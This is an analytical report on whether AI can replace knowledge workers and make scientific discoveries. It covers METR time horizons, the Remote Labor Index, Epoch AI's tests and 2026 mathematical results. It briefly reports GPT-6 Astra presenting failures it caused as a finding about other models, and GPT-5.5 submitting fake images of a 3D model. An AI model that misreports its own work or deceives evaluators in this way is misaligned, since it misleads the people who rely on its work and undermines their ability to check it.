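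METR rejects the idea, held by many people who share its graph, that the graph is a sign AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes it too. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. When METR's researchers judged the AI's work as a whole rather than by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found a similar gap when its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

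### From single tasks to weeks of work

Small error rates become serious when each step depends on the last. Suppose closing a company's accounts takes 20 steps, any error spoils the result, and errors occur independently. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of getting all 20 right. At 99.5% per step, the chance rises to about 90%.

| Success at each step | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
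|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A system that gets 98% of single steps right looks almost the same on a benchmark as one that gets 99.5% right. Over 100 dependent steps, however, the second system finishes more than four times as often. A system with an impressive score can therefore produce disappointing results at work, and a small improvement in the score can make a big practical difference.

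But real errors are not independent. METR found that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a system fails only at certain kinds of work, chains of tasks that don't include that work will succeed more often than the table suggests, but a drop-in worker has to do that work too.

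Workers also correct their own mistakes. If the 98% system notices and repairs three-quarters of its errors before they do any damage, only 0.5% of its steps go wrong, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 67% to 90%. Noticing mistakes may therefore matter as much as avoiding them, and current models don't notice them reliably. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A human researcher might have made the same mistake, but would probably have become suspicious when so many answers came back empty.

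Running a business is a still harder test, because mistakes accumulate. A café manager who forgets to order milk on Monday will have annoyed customers on Tuesday. 80,000 Hours discussed trials in which AIs managed a real café and a shop, and the AIs struggled. Both trials were small, and managing a café is only partly knowledge work, so they are better evidence that AIs struggle with long-running work in general than that they can't do any particular office job.

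Testing such competence properly is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 specialist hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. With tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours, the same test would take 16,000 hours. Comparing AI with people is becoming unaffordable just as AI is reaching the task lengths that matter most for employment.

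### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a real job by testing AI on complete commissions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report, it contains 240 real projects from 358 verified freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, an average of about $600 each.

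An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human graders compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
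| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 16.1% |

Part of the improvement came from better software around the models. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back until the work passed or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for the other models. This makes the comparison less fair, but even $150 is only a quarter of the average price of a project. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its success rate would still have been 14.6%.

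Fable 5.2 has since done considerably better, so 16.1% is a floor for what AI can do in December 2026. Mowshowitz takes the gain as proof that the model can handle tasks that were impossible before.

The index also shows that the time horizon is a poor guide to performance on other kinds of work. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, close to the median length of these projects. If the projects were as hard for AI as software tasks of the same length, it would be expected to complete about half of them, but it completed one in 24. Success also didn't fall as projects got longer. Longer programming tasks are harder for AI, but for a ring design or an animated advertisement, other things matter more than length, such as whether the model can use the right program and see that a prong looks crude.

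Human graders were essential. The Center for AI Safety tried AI graders tuned on older models, but these overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, and only a grader who opened the model itself could tell. This weakens the case for simply having AI workers check each other, although the critic agent did improve the final results.

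The projects are weighted heavily towards design and media, so the index probably underestimates how well AI can do office work such as summarizing contracts. But the projects are easier than a real job in one respect, because each comes with a brief and the necessary files, while an employee often has to find out what the problem is and who has the files.

### AI at one employer

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. The researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed them all. Hong and colleagues report that by October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

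That does not mean AI could do 65% of the work, because somebody would still have had to revise or reject the result of every task, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. For example, the models were good at suggesting research directions but poor at turning them into experiments a person could run. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, with plenty of examples, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

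A month later, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models, including those two, and none met the employee standard. The test covered only one small research group, whose work may be harder than most. But it matches the definition of a drop-in worker unusually closely, because the people who judged the results would otherwise have done the work themselves.

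Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step and has removed it from the test.

### Jobs that change

Removing the chart task made the test harder, and the labour market changes in a similar way as AI takes over simple jobs. In 2022 a small business might have paid a freelancer on Upwork to write a product description. By 2025 the owner would probably have tried a chatbot first and posted the job only if the result was bad. The simple jobs disappear from the market, leaving those that AI can't yet do. An AI could therefore learn to do almost everything that freelancers did in 2022 without ever being able to do most of what freelancers are doing at the time. On this view, the threshold for a drop-in worker keeps moving, and AI might become dangerously capable before anyone can say that the threshold has been reached.

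One solution is to use a fixed set of past jobs as the test. An AI reaches the threshold for January 2022 if it can do 90% of the knowledge jobs of that date as well as the people who held them, whatever has happened to those jobs since. This solves the problem of definition, but old projects and their solutions may end up in training data, and the testers need enough information about each job to recreate it.

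A fixed set of past jobs is suitable for tracking progress, but a manager hiring in 2026 needs to know whether AI can do the job she is advertising now, which may consist mainly of tasks AI has not taken over. A forecast is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it covers past or present jobs.

Employment data show jobs changing more than disappearing. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and more than two million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the fields most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Profiles, education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to have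 begun treating freelancers in these fields as more interchangeable and giving more weight to price.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also finds that demand is shifting, that clients are asking for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from the impression that AI creates work, but the two studies are compatible, because writing jobs can become scarcer while demand grows for people who can build AI customer service systems.

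If clients were already replacing freelancers wholesale, one would expect a fall much larger than 7%. But the data end before Fable 5 came out, so they don't cover the newest models. Employment need not collapse even if AI can do most of the work. If AI did 90% of every job at almost no cost and firms responded by producing ten times as much, the remaining 10% would keep as many people busy as before.

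### Which variants AI has reached

| Variant | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some tasks in many jobs | Reached |
| At least 10% of whole freelance projects | Reached on the Remote Labor Index |
| Most tasks in every knowledge job | Not shown, because tests cover too few jobs |
| Every task in 10% of jobs, with ordinary instructions | Not shown |
| Every task in 50% of jobs, with ordinary instructions | Not shown, and the evidence points against it |
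| Every task in 90% of jobs, with ordinary instructions | Almost certainly not reached |
| Every task in 10% of jobs, after costly set-up | Open |

An AI that completes 16% of freelance projects has not replaced 16% of freelancers, because each freelancer does many projects and the AI's successes are scattered among them.

The 90% variant would require AI to handle almost all knowledge work, but the best models still fall short at fairly ordinary parts of it, including graphic design, data analysis and research planning. The case against the 50% variant is weaker because it rests largely on one research group and on projects that lean towards design. Fable 5.2's gains show that such evidence can quickly go out of date.

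The 10% variants are the hardest to judge. Some narrow remote jobs consist mostly of well-specified tasks with checkable results, and an AI might well do them after months of adaptation. None of these tests gives an AI that much preparation for a single employer, so they can't settle the question. Firms could settle it with a direct trial in which they fill a few hundred ordinary vacancies at random with either a person or an AI, give both the same handover, and ask the managers after three months whom they would keep.

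## What scientific discovery requires beyond doing known tasks

An employer can judge an AI bookkeeper by comparing its accounts with those of good bookkeepers, but there is no existing answer to compare a new discovery with. This is the main reason to treat discovery as a separate threshold from taking over a job.

### The argument for a separate threshold

The argument rests on three premises:

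- An AI can learn a job from examples of people doing it well. Companies hold millions of closed accounts, reviewed contracts and answered emails.
- A discovery has no such examples. Before 1905, no text contained special relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of space and time, for a model to imitate.
- Skills learned from examples carry over to similar tasks but not reliably to very different ones.

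If all three hold, an AI could take over every job in an accounting firm and still never discover anything. This does not rule out the same system doing both.

Human careers give the last premise some support. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, recalls being a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, then being shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He had trouble inventing anything that was not already in a book.

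The premise about missing examples is the weakest. A model can't study the discovery it is about to make, but it can study thousands of earlier ones, although published papers usually leave out the dead ends. A system may need no examples if a computer can check its answers. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself. The argument is therefore weaker for mathematics than for biology, where checking one idea may take a laboratory months.

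One objection is that much research is skilled routine work. First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, uses small problems that came up in mathematicians' own work. Scientific American describes such problems as mathematicians' stock-in-trade, the kind they might give a talented graduate student. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). If most research is like this, an AI that can do a mathematician's job will make discoveries as part of that job, and discovery doesn't need a separate threshold.

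Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, replies that machines produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, which was always the "residue" of the work rather than its product. Wolf similarly thinks that a few major shifts account for most of a century's progress. But the First Proof team looked for problems that needed some originality, so routine and original research are not sharply separated. The objection succeeds for the easier discoveries, which are part of an ordinary research job, but it does not show that an AI able to make those will also make the hardest ones.

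### Six conditions for a discovery

Six conditions cover most of what people ask of an AI discovery. Each can fail on its own.

1. The result is new. In 1994 a medical researcher published a method for measuring the area under a blood-sugar curve. It was the trapezoidal rule, which mathematicians had known for centuries.
2. The result is true, and others can check it. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra presented failures that it had caused itself as a finding about other models.
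3. The result matters to the field. The product of two random 500-digit numbers is almost certainly new and is easy to check, but no mathematician wants to know it.
4. The AI chose or reshaped the question. An AI that proves a famous conjecture because someone asked it to has not done so.
5. The decisive steps were the AI's own. In 1976 a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map by checking well over a thousand cases. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had worked out why those cases would be enough.
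6. People can understand and use the result. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, so it has had little impact.

Few people dispute that a discovery must be new, true and important, though a field may take years to judge its importance. The discovery-level milestone defined earlier requires all three, and also requires the AI to take decisive steps. It does not require the AI to choose the question or people to understand the answer, the two conditions people disagree about most.

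Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argues in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* that solving a conjecture is not enough, and that AI must come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own. That standard would exclude some celebrated human work. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for solving a sphere-packing problem that Cohn had tried to solve for many years. Few would deny that she made a discovery, even though she did not pose the problem. Whether someone also posed the question is therefore more useful for grading a discovery than for deciding whether it is one.

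People disagree mainly about how to apply the condition about decisive steps. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 attempted proofs and one of them is correct. If a computer finds the correct one, the AI has done nearly all the work, but if a mathematician has to read the attempts and recognise the promising one, she has made part of the discovery, even if she writes none of the proof.

### Whether people must understand the result

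Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal issued the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026 (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but object to AI companies using these problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into a textbook. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage the field. They add that rushed announcements leave no time for a proper write-up or for crediting earlier work.

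Before these results, the mathematician Bill Thurston, whom Bessis quotes in *The fall of the theorem economy*, held that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Cohn argues that people who lack understanding usually can't tell which question would help them, so a machine that only supplies answers is much less useful than it sounds. In his experience, current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation.

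In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point but asks why anyone should assume that AI will stay bad at it. He also finds it strange to blame machines for producing a lot of output when universities have long rewarded mathematicians for doing so.

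In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) accepts part of the medallists' worry. He can imagine a future, which he finds disturbing, where fewer economists carry the basic insights of their subject in their heads because they can get the right answer from an AI. He still expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economics.

Much of this disagreement comes from combining two requirements, that people understand a result and that they can use it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what will happen if AI produces answers in physics that people don't understand. An engineer may still find a reliable formula worth having. In pure mathematics the two requirements are harder to separate, because theorems are used mainly in further mathematics.

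The medallists' declaration is about what AI results are worth to mathematics, and does not deny that AI has produced them. A correct proof that nobody understands can reach the discovery milestone but fail the medallists' standard. It may meet that standard years later, once someone has explained it.

### Three grades of discovery

Discoveries differ in how much was already in place when the work began.

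- Answering a posed question. Someone has stated the problem and usually knows what would count as a solution. Viazovska's proof belongs here.
- Finding an unsuspected fact. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing in his laboratory when it should have been dark, and so discovered X-rays. He had to see that something was odd and decide that it was worth weeks of work.
- Forming a new concept or theory. Around 1900 Max Planck had a formula that matched measurements of heat radiation well. As Zhang (2026) recounts in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, he kept asking why it worked and ended up proposing that energy comes in separate portions.

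The grades describe kinds of work, not their value, and one kind can lead to another. In the 1830s Évariste Galois wanted to know which equations have solutions that can be written with roots. To answer that posed question, he developed the idea of a group, which is now central to algebra.

A new concept can also be minor. *-Cohesive Rings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents an algebra concept that a language model proposed, with some handholding and cherrypicking by a human. It would be absurd to rank that above a proof of the Riemann hypothesis just because it is a concept. A forecast about AI discoveries therefore needs to state both the grade of discovery and how important the result must be.

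### The pre-relativity test

Hassabis has long used relativity as his example of what AI can't yet do. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. In other versions of the test, the training data ends before 1905 and the model has to find special relativity.

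The version with the earlier cutoff shows how hard the result would be to grade. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes the experiment of 1887 in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for it. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them. If c is the speed of light, L the length of each path and v the Earth's speed through the ether, the round trips should take

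along the motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

across the motion: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The trip along the direction of motion should therefore take slightly longer, but the experiment did not show the expected difference. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink in the direction of travel. If the path along the motion shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the two times become equal, and the result is compatible with an ether. Einstein instead abandoned the ether and assumed that light has the same speed for every observer. He derived the same factor, but as a property of space and time.

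An AI that had read everything up to 1904 could explain Michelson and Morley's result by repeating Lorentz. Graders who looked only at predictions would have to pass it, because Lorentz's finished theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's. To tell whether the AI had reinterpreted space and time or only modified the old theory, graders would have to judge its explanation, and because they already know the right answer, they may read too much into a vague sentence.

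With a 1911 cutoff, the model's training data would already include special relativity and Einstein's 1907 idea that a person in a closed lift can't tell steady acceleration from gravity. The model would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time, with very few measurements to go on.

That scarcity is central to the argument in *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026). Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain an observation. He argues that Einstein had too little data for induction and could not deduce his starting assumptions, so he must have reached them by abduction. He thinks a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of those assumptions but is structurally incapable of inventing them. He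 suggests that models of the physical world, built from images and other sensory data, might supply what is missing.

The history supports Zahavy's account of Einstein better than his claim about machines. Language models already make simple abductions, such as guessing from an error message which line of a program is wrong. But in these cases the model can choose from causes that programmers have met many times. Einstein had to come up with an explanation nobody had thought of, and history cannot show that a language model will never do the same.

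### Models trained on old texts

Several teams have built models for such tests. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares five of them. The table's last column shows how many more bits the basic version of each model needs to encode text from after its cutoff than text from before it. A large increase suggests that the later world is unfamiliar to the model.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Relativity before the cutoff | Extra bits for later text |
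|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | Special and general | 41% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | Special only | 30% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | Neither | 40% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 340 million | Neither | 35% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | Neither | 19% |

These averages can't rule out leaks, since a few stray sentences about relativity would hardly change them. Zhang reports that Nick Levine and colleagues' model, which has a 1930 cutoff, sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s. Old documents often carry wrong dates, and digital copies include later material.

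Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to really attempting the test. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to Zhang, it once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but didn't follow the connections between the phenomena. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift, so even if it had found general relativity, Einstein would have supplied one of the decisive steps.

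Models with suitably limited knowledge are also not very capable. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world of 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers. When they had to write answers freely, they could not compete with commercial models, which are also trained on later text.

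Asking a modern model to forget what it knows does not solve the problem either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and asked which was the reinterpretation. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time with disguised names, about what guessing would give. It scored 100% on relativity with either set of names because it recognised the algebra, but got only 17 of the other 48 disguised trials right. Relativity, the most famous case, is therefore one of the worst for testing a modern model, which can recognise it from a single formula.

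A failure on these tests is weak evidence about the best current systems, because the models trained only on old text are far smaller. Nearly any physicist in 1904 would probably have failed them too. A pass would be very strong evidence that AI can form a major new theory, provided the model's training data contained no later text, the prompts gave no hints, and no person picked through thousands of answers.

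### The abstraction barrier

The DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* gives a reason why such a pass might never come, a hypothesis by co-author Alexander Lerchner called the abstraction barrier. People formed concepts such as force by observing and handling the physical world, then wrote about them. Models learn these concepts from the writing and can recombine them. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover a new basic concept, because that requires a being whose experiences connect symbols to reality. If he is right, AI may be superhuman only in speed and memory, and its rapid progress on benchmarks reflects mastery of ideas that people already had.

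Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a more extreme version of the pre-relativity test, in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only science known before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. To make such a discovery, an AI would have to form concepts from raw data and test them against reality. Progress towards superintelligence could then slow to the speed of experiments, since a faster computer doesn't make a chemical reaction any faster.

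They leave open whether the barrier is real and mention two ways around it. Many copies of an AI working together might far exceed human ability even if no single copy could form a new concept, and new training methods based on interaction might remove the barrier.

The thought experiment also proves less than it seems to, because a brilliant person shut in a library in 1660 would not have reached general relativity either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries, many experiments and the work of thousands of people. A fair comparison would give the AI a similar community, instruments and time.

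Mathematics is a problem for the hypothesis because its concepts need not come from the senses. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan told Nature that an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026 was a genuine conceptual advance. Zhang reports that Mullainathan thinks the AI introduced some small new abstractions on the way to the answer, although it was combining ideas from the existing literature. If Mullainathan is right, AI can form new concepts at least on a small scale, but how far that ability extends is an open question.

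Mullainathan's own work in physics is less encouraging. He and his colleagues gave a model the motions of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system. This suggests that a model can learn from data without finding the concept that explains the data. It also counts against the idea that raw data would be enough to overcome the barrier, because this model learned from planetary motions rather than human writing.

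### Filling gaps between known facts

Wolf argues, less metaphysically, that language models do "manifold filling": if known facts are points on a surface, models fill in the spaces between them. Models make good students because they give the answers that teachers and examiners expect. Einstein and Copernicus rejected what nearly everyone around them believed, but Wolf thinks current training produces "yes-men on servers". In an interview with Fortune (2025), he added that models predict the most likely continuation, whereas people seeking great discoveries want the most interesting one.

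Wolf regarded move 37, with which DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised and impressed Go players in 2016, as a straight-A answer to a question already set by the rules of Go. He thought the equivalent of an Einstein-level breakthrough would be to invent Go. He also predicted that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians', but said this would not count as such a breakthrough, so the AI proofs of 2026 do not refute him. As a better test, he suggested giving a model a recent discovery that it can't have read about and seeing whether it asks the right questions.

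Wolf's surface metaphor is hard to apply, however. Special relativity filled a gap between Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, using a factor that Lorentz had already written down. If this counts as filling a gap, then filling gaps can be revolutionary. If it doesn't, Wolf needs a way to distinguish filling gaps from revolutionary discovery before the outcome is known.

The point about likely continuations applies best to a model's initial training on text. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct step even if it looked unlikely beforehand. Wolf also limits his claim to current trends and incentives. His argument still mostly holds for asking questions, because a computer can check a proof but can't yet score how fruitful a question will be.

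By Wolf's own estimate, paradigm shifts happen perhaps once or twice a year, in a world with millions of researchers. Most scientists make discoveries without ever producing one. An AI that has not produced one might still be as good as nearly all scientists, so a forecaster who requires a paradigm shift is comparing AI with a handful of exceptional people.

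## Which AI results of 2025 and 2026 count as discoveries

By the standard that applies to ordinary scientists, AI made several discoveries in 2026, though it has not yet produced a paradigm shift. None of its 2025 results are comparable. When an internal OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the first prominent open problem, central to its subfield, that AI had solved autonomously. The mathematical results since then are all new, true and important. They differ mainly in how much of the decisive work the AI did and in how well people understand the outcome. In biology and in AI research itself, it is doubtful whether the results are new, true and important at all.

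### The unit distance problem

Put n points on a sheet of paper and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how large that count can be. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A carefully rescaled grid does slightly better, with

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, so that the exponent would always sink back to 1.

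OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny in practice, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed gain in the exponent.

Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with number systems that have richer symmetries and therefore many more differences of length one. It showed that suitable systems exist by using theorems well known to number theorists. Nobody had expected those theorems to matter for points in a plane.

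People contributed little to the proof. OpenAI's staff gave the model a collection of Erdős's problems as a test. They had not trained it specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

Experts were more divided about how much the result had taught them. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought that a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need completely new insights. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new. In the companion paper, the mathematician Thomas Bloom gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether people now understand discrete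 geometry better, because number theory turns out to have much more to offer the subject than anyone suspected. Most good papers by human mathematicians would get no higher praise. The result is the clearest case of an AI reaching the discovery-level milestone, though far from the most famous.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near a point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture was that the map as a whole could then be undone, so two different inputs would never give the same output.

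In July 2026 a map found with Claude Fable showed that this is false in three dimensions. It turns x, y and z into

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this in a few minutes using basic arithmetic with fractions.

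Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives a formula for the number of nonconstant terms the determinant could have contained. That number is 1,329, and all of them had to cancel. A polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find the map by brute force.

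How much humans contributed is less certain here than in the unit distance case. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, published the map on July 20. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. They also verified the map independently in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki warned in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* that the result took more than a one-line prompt and that such a search requires real insight, though he did not know how much of it was Alpöge's.

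Mathematicians understood the result almost at once. Tao's explanation, published the next day, starts from the fact that a typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors. It can therefore be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, depending on which factor stands alone. Multiplication sends all three pairs to the same cubic, but a small change to one pair never turns it into another. The counterexample is a three-dimensional slice of this multiplication map. Tao confirmed by calculation that the right slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, but he had no fully satisfying geometric reason why.

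### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. For n points, the textbook methods take about n³ steps. After decades of very small improvements, computer scientists hypothesized that no method could lower either exponent, and they used these two hypotheses as evidence that many other problems are hard.

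Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 and credits Claude with discovering the algorithm that refutes the hypotheses. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, and the algorithm's overhead would far exceed that saving. As with the unit distance problem, the result matters because experts had believed that no such improvement existed.

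Earlier researchers had done much of the groundwork by finding reductions, or ways to convert both problems into a question about triangles in a network. In the version the algorithm solves, two groups of N points are linked through a small middle group of D points, and the task is to count the middle points that certain pairs have in common. Checking the pairs one at a time is slow. Multiplying two matrices gives the counts for all N² pairs at once, but most of them are not needed. The published algorithm adapts a matrix multiplication method from 1982 and performs only the operations needed for the wanted pairs. When D is small enough, it takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than it would take to write down all N² counts.

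Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who specialize in matrix multiplication, had already tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. This is good evidence that the missing step was hard and that Claude supplied it. They then simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm, and Claude verified the main results in Lean. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month, so specialists understand the idea well enough to rework it.

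The case also shows how much an AI discovery can depend on earlier human work. Researchers had built the reductions to show that problems were hard, and the same reductions extended a single new algorithm to dozens of those problems. Claude did not have to find any of those connections. Mathematicians also rely on earlier theorems, and their results still count as discoveries.

### The Riemann hypothesis

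Alpöge's proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial of degree d that vanishes m times at each solution. A polynomial of degree d can't have more than d zeros, counted with repetition, so there are at most d/m solutions. The difficulty is that counting repeated zeros relies on something like differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

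Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the two of them combine two very different ideas in a toy version of the problem, and he found the right setting for trying the same thing in earnest. Claude then proposed replacing repeated zeros with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain's length grows like the square root of the range of primes under study, so primes up to a million would need about a thousand links. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

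Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, draws the opposite lesson in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). He argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided it extensively over months. Alpöge did guide Claude, but Claude may not have needed all of that guidance, and nobody has published a trial in which it worked without him. Still, Alpöge's account supports Marcus on one important point, because the toy problem and the setting that led to Claude's idea were partly or wholly Alpöge's.

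The result is therefore best described as a joint discovery, since Claude took at least one decisive step and probably most of the later ones, but not all of them. That makes the unit distance result a stronger case for the discovery milestone than the proof of the most famous problem in mathematics.

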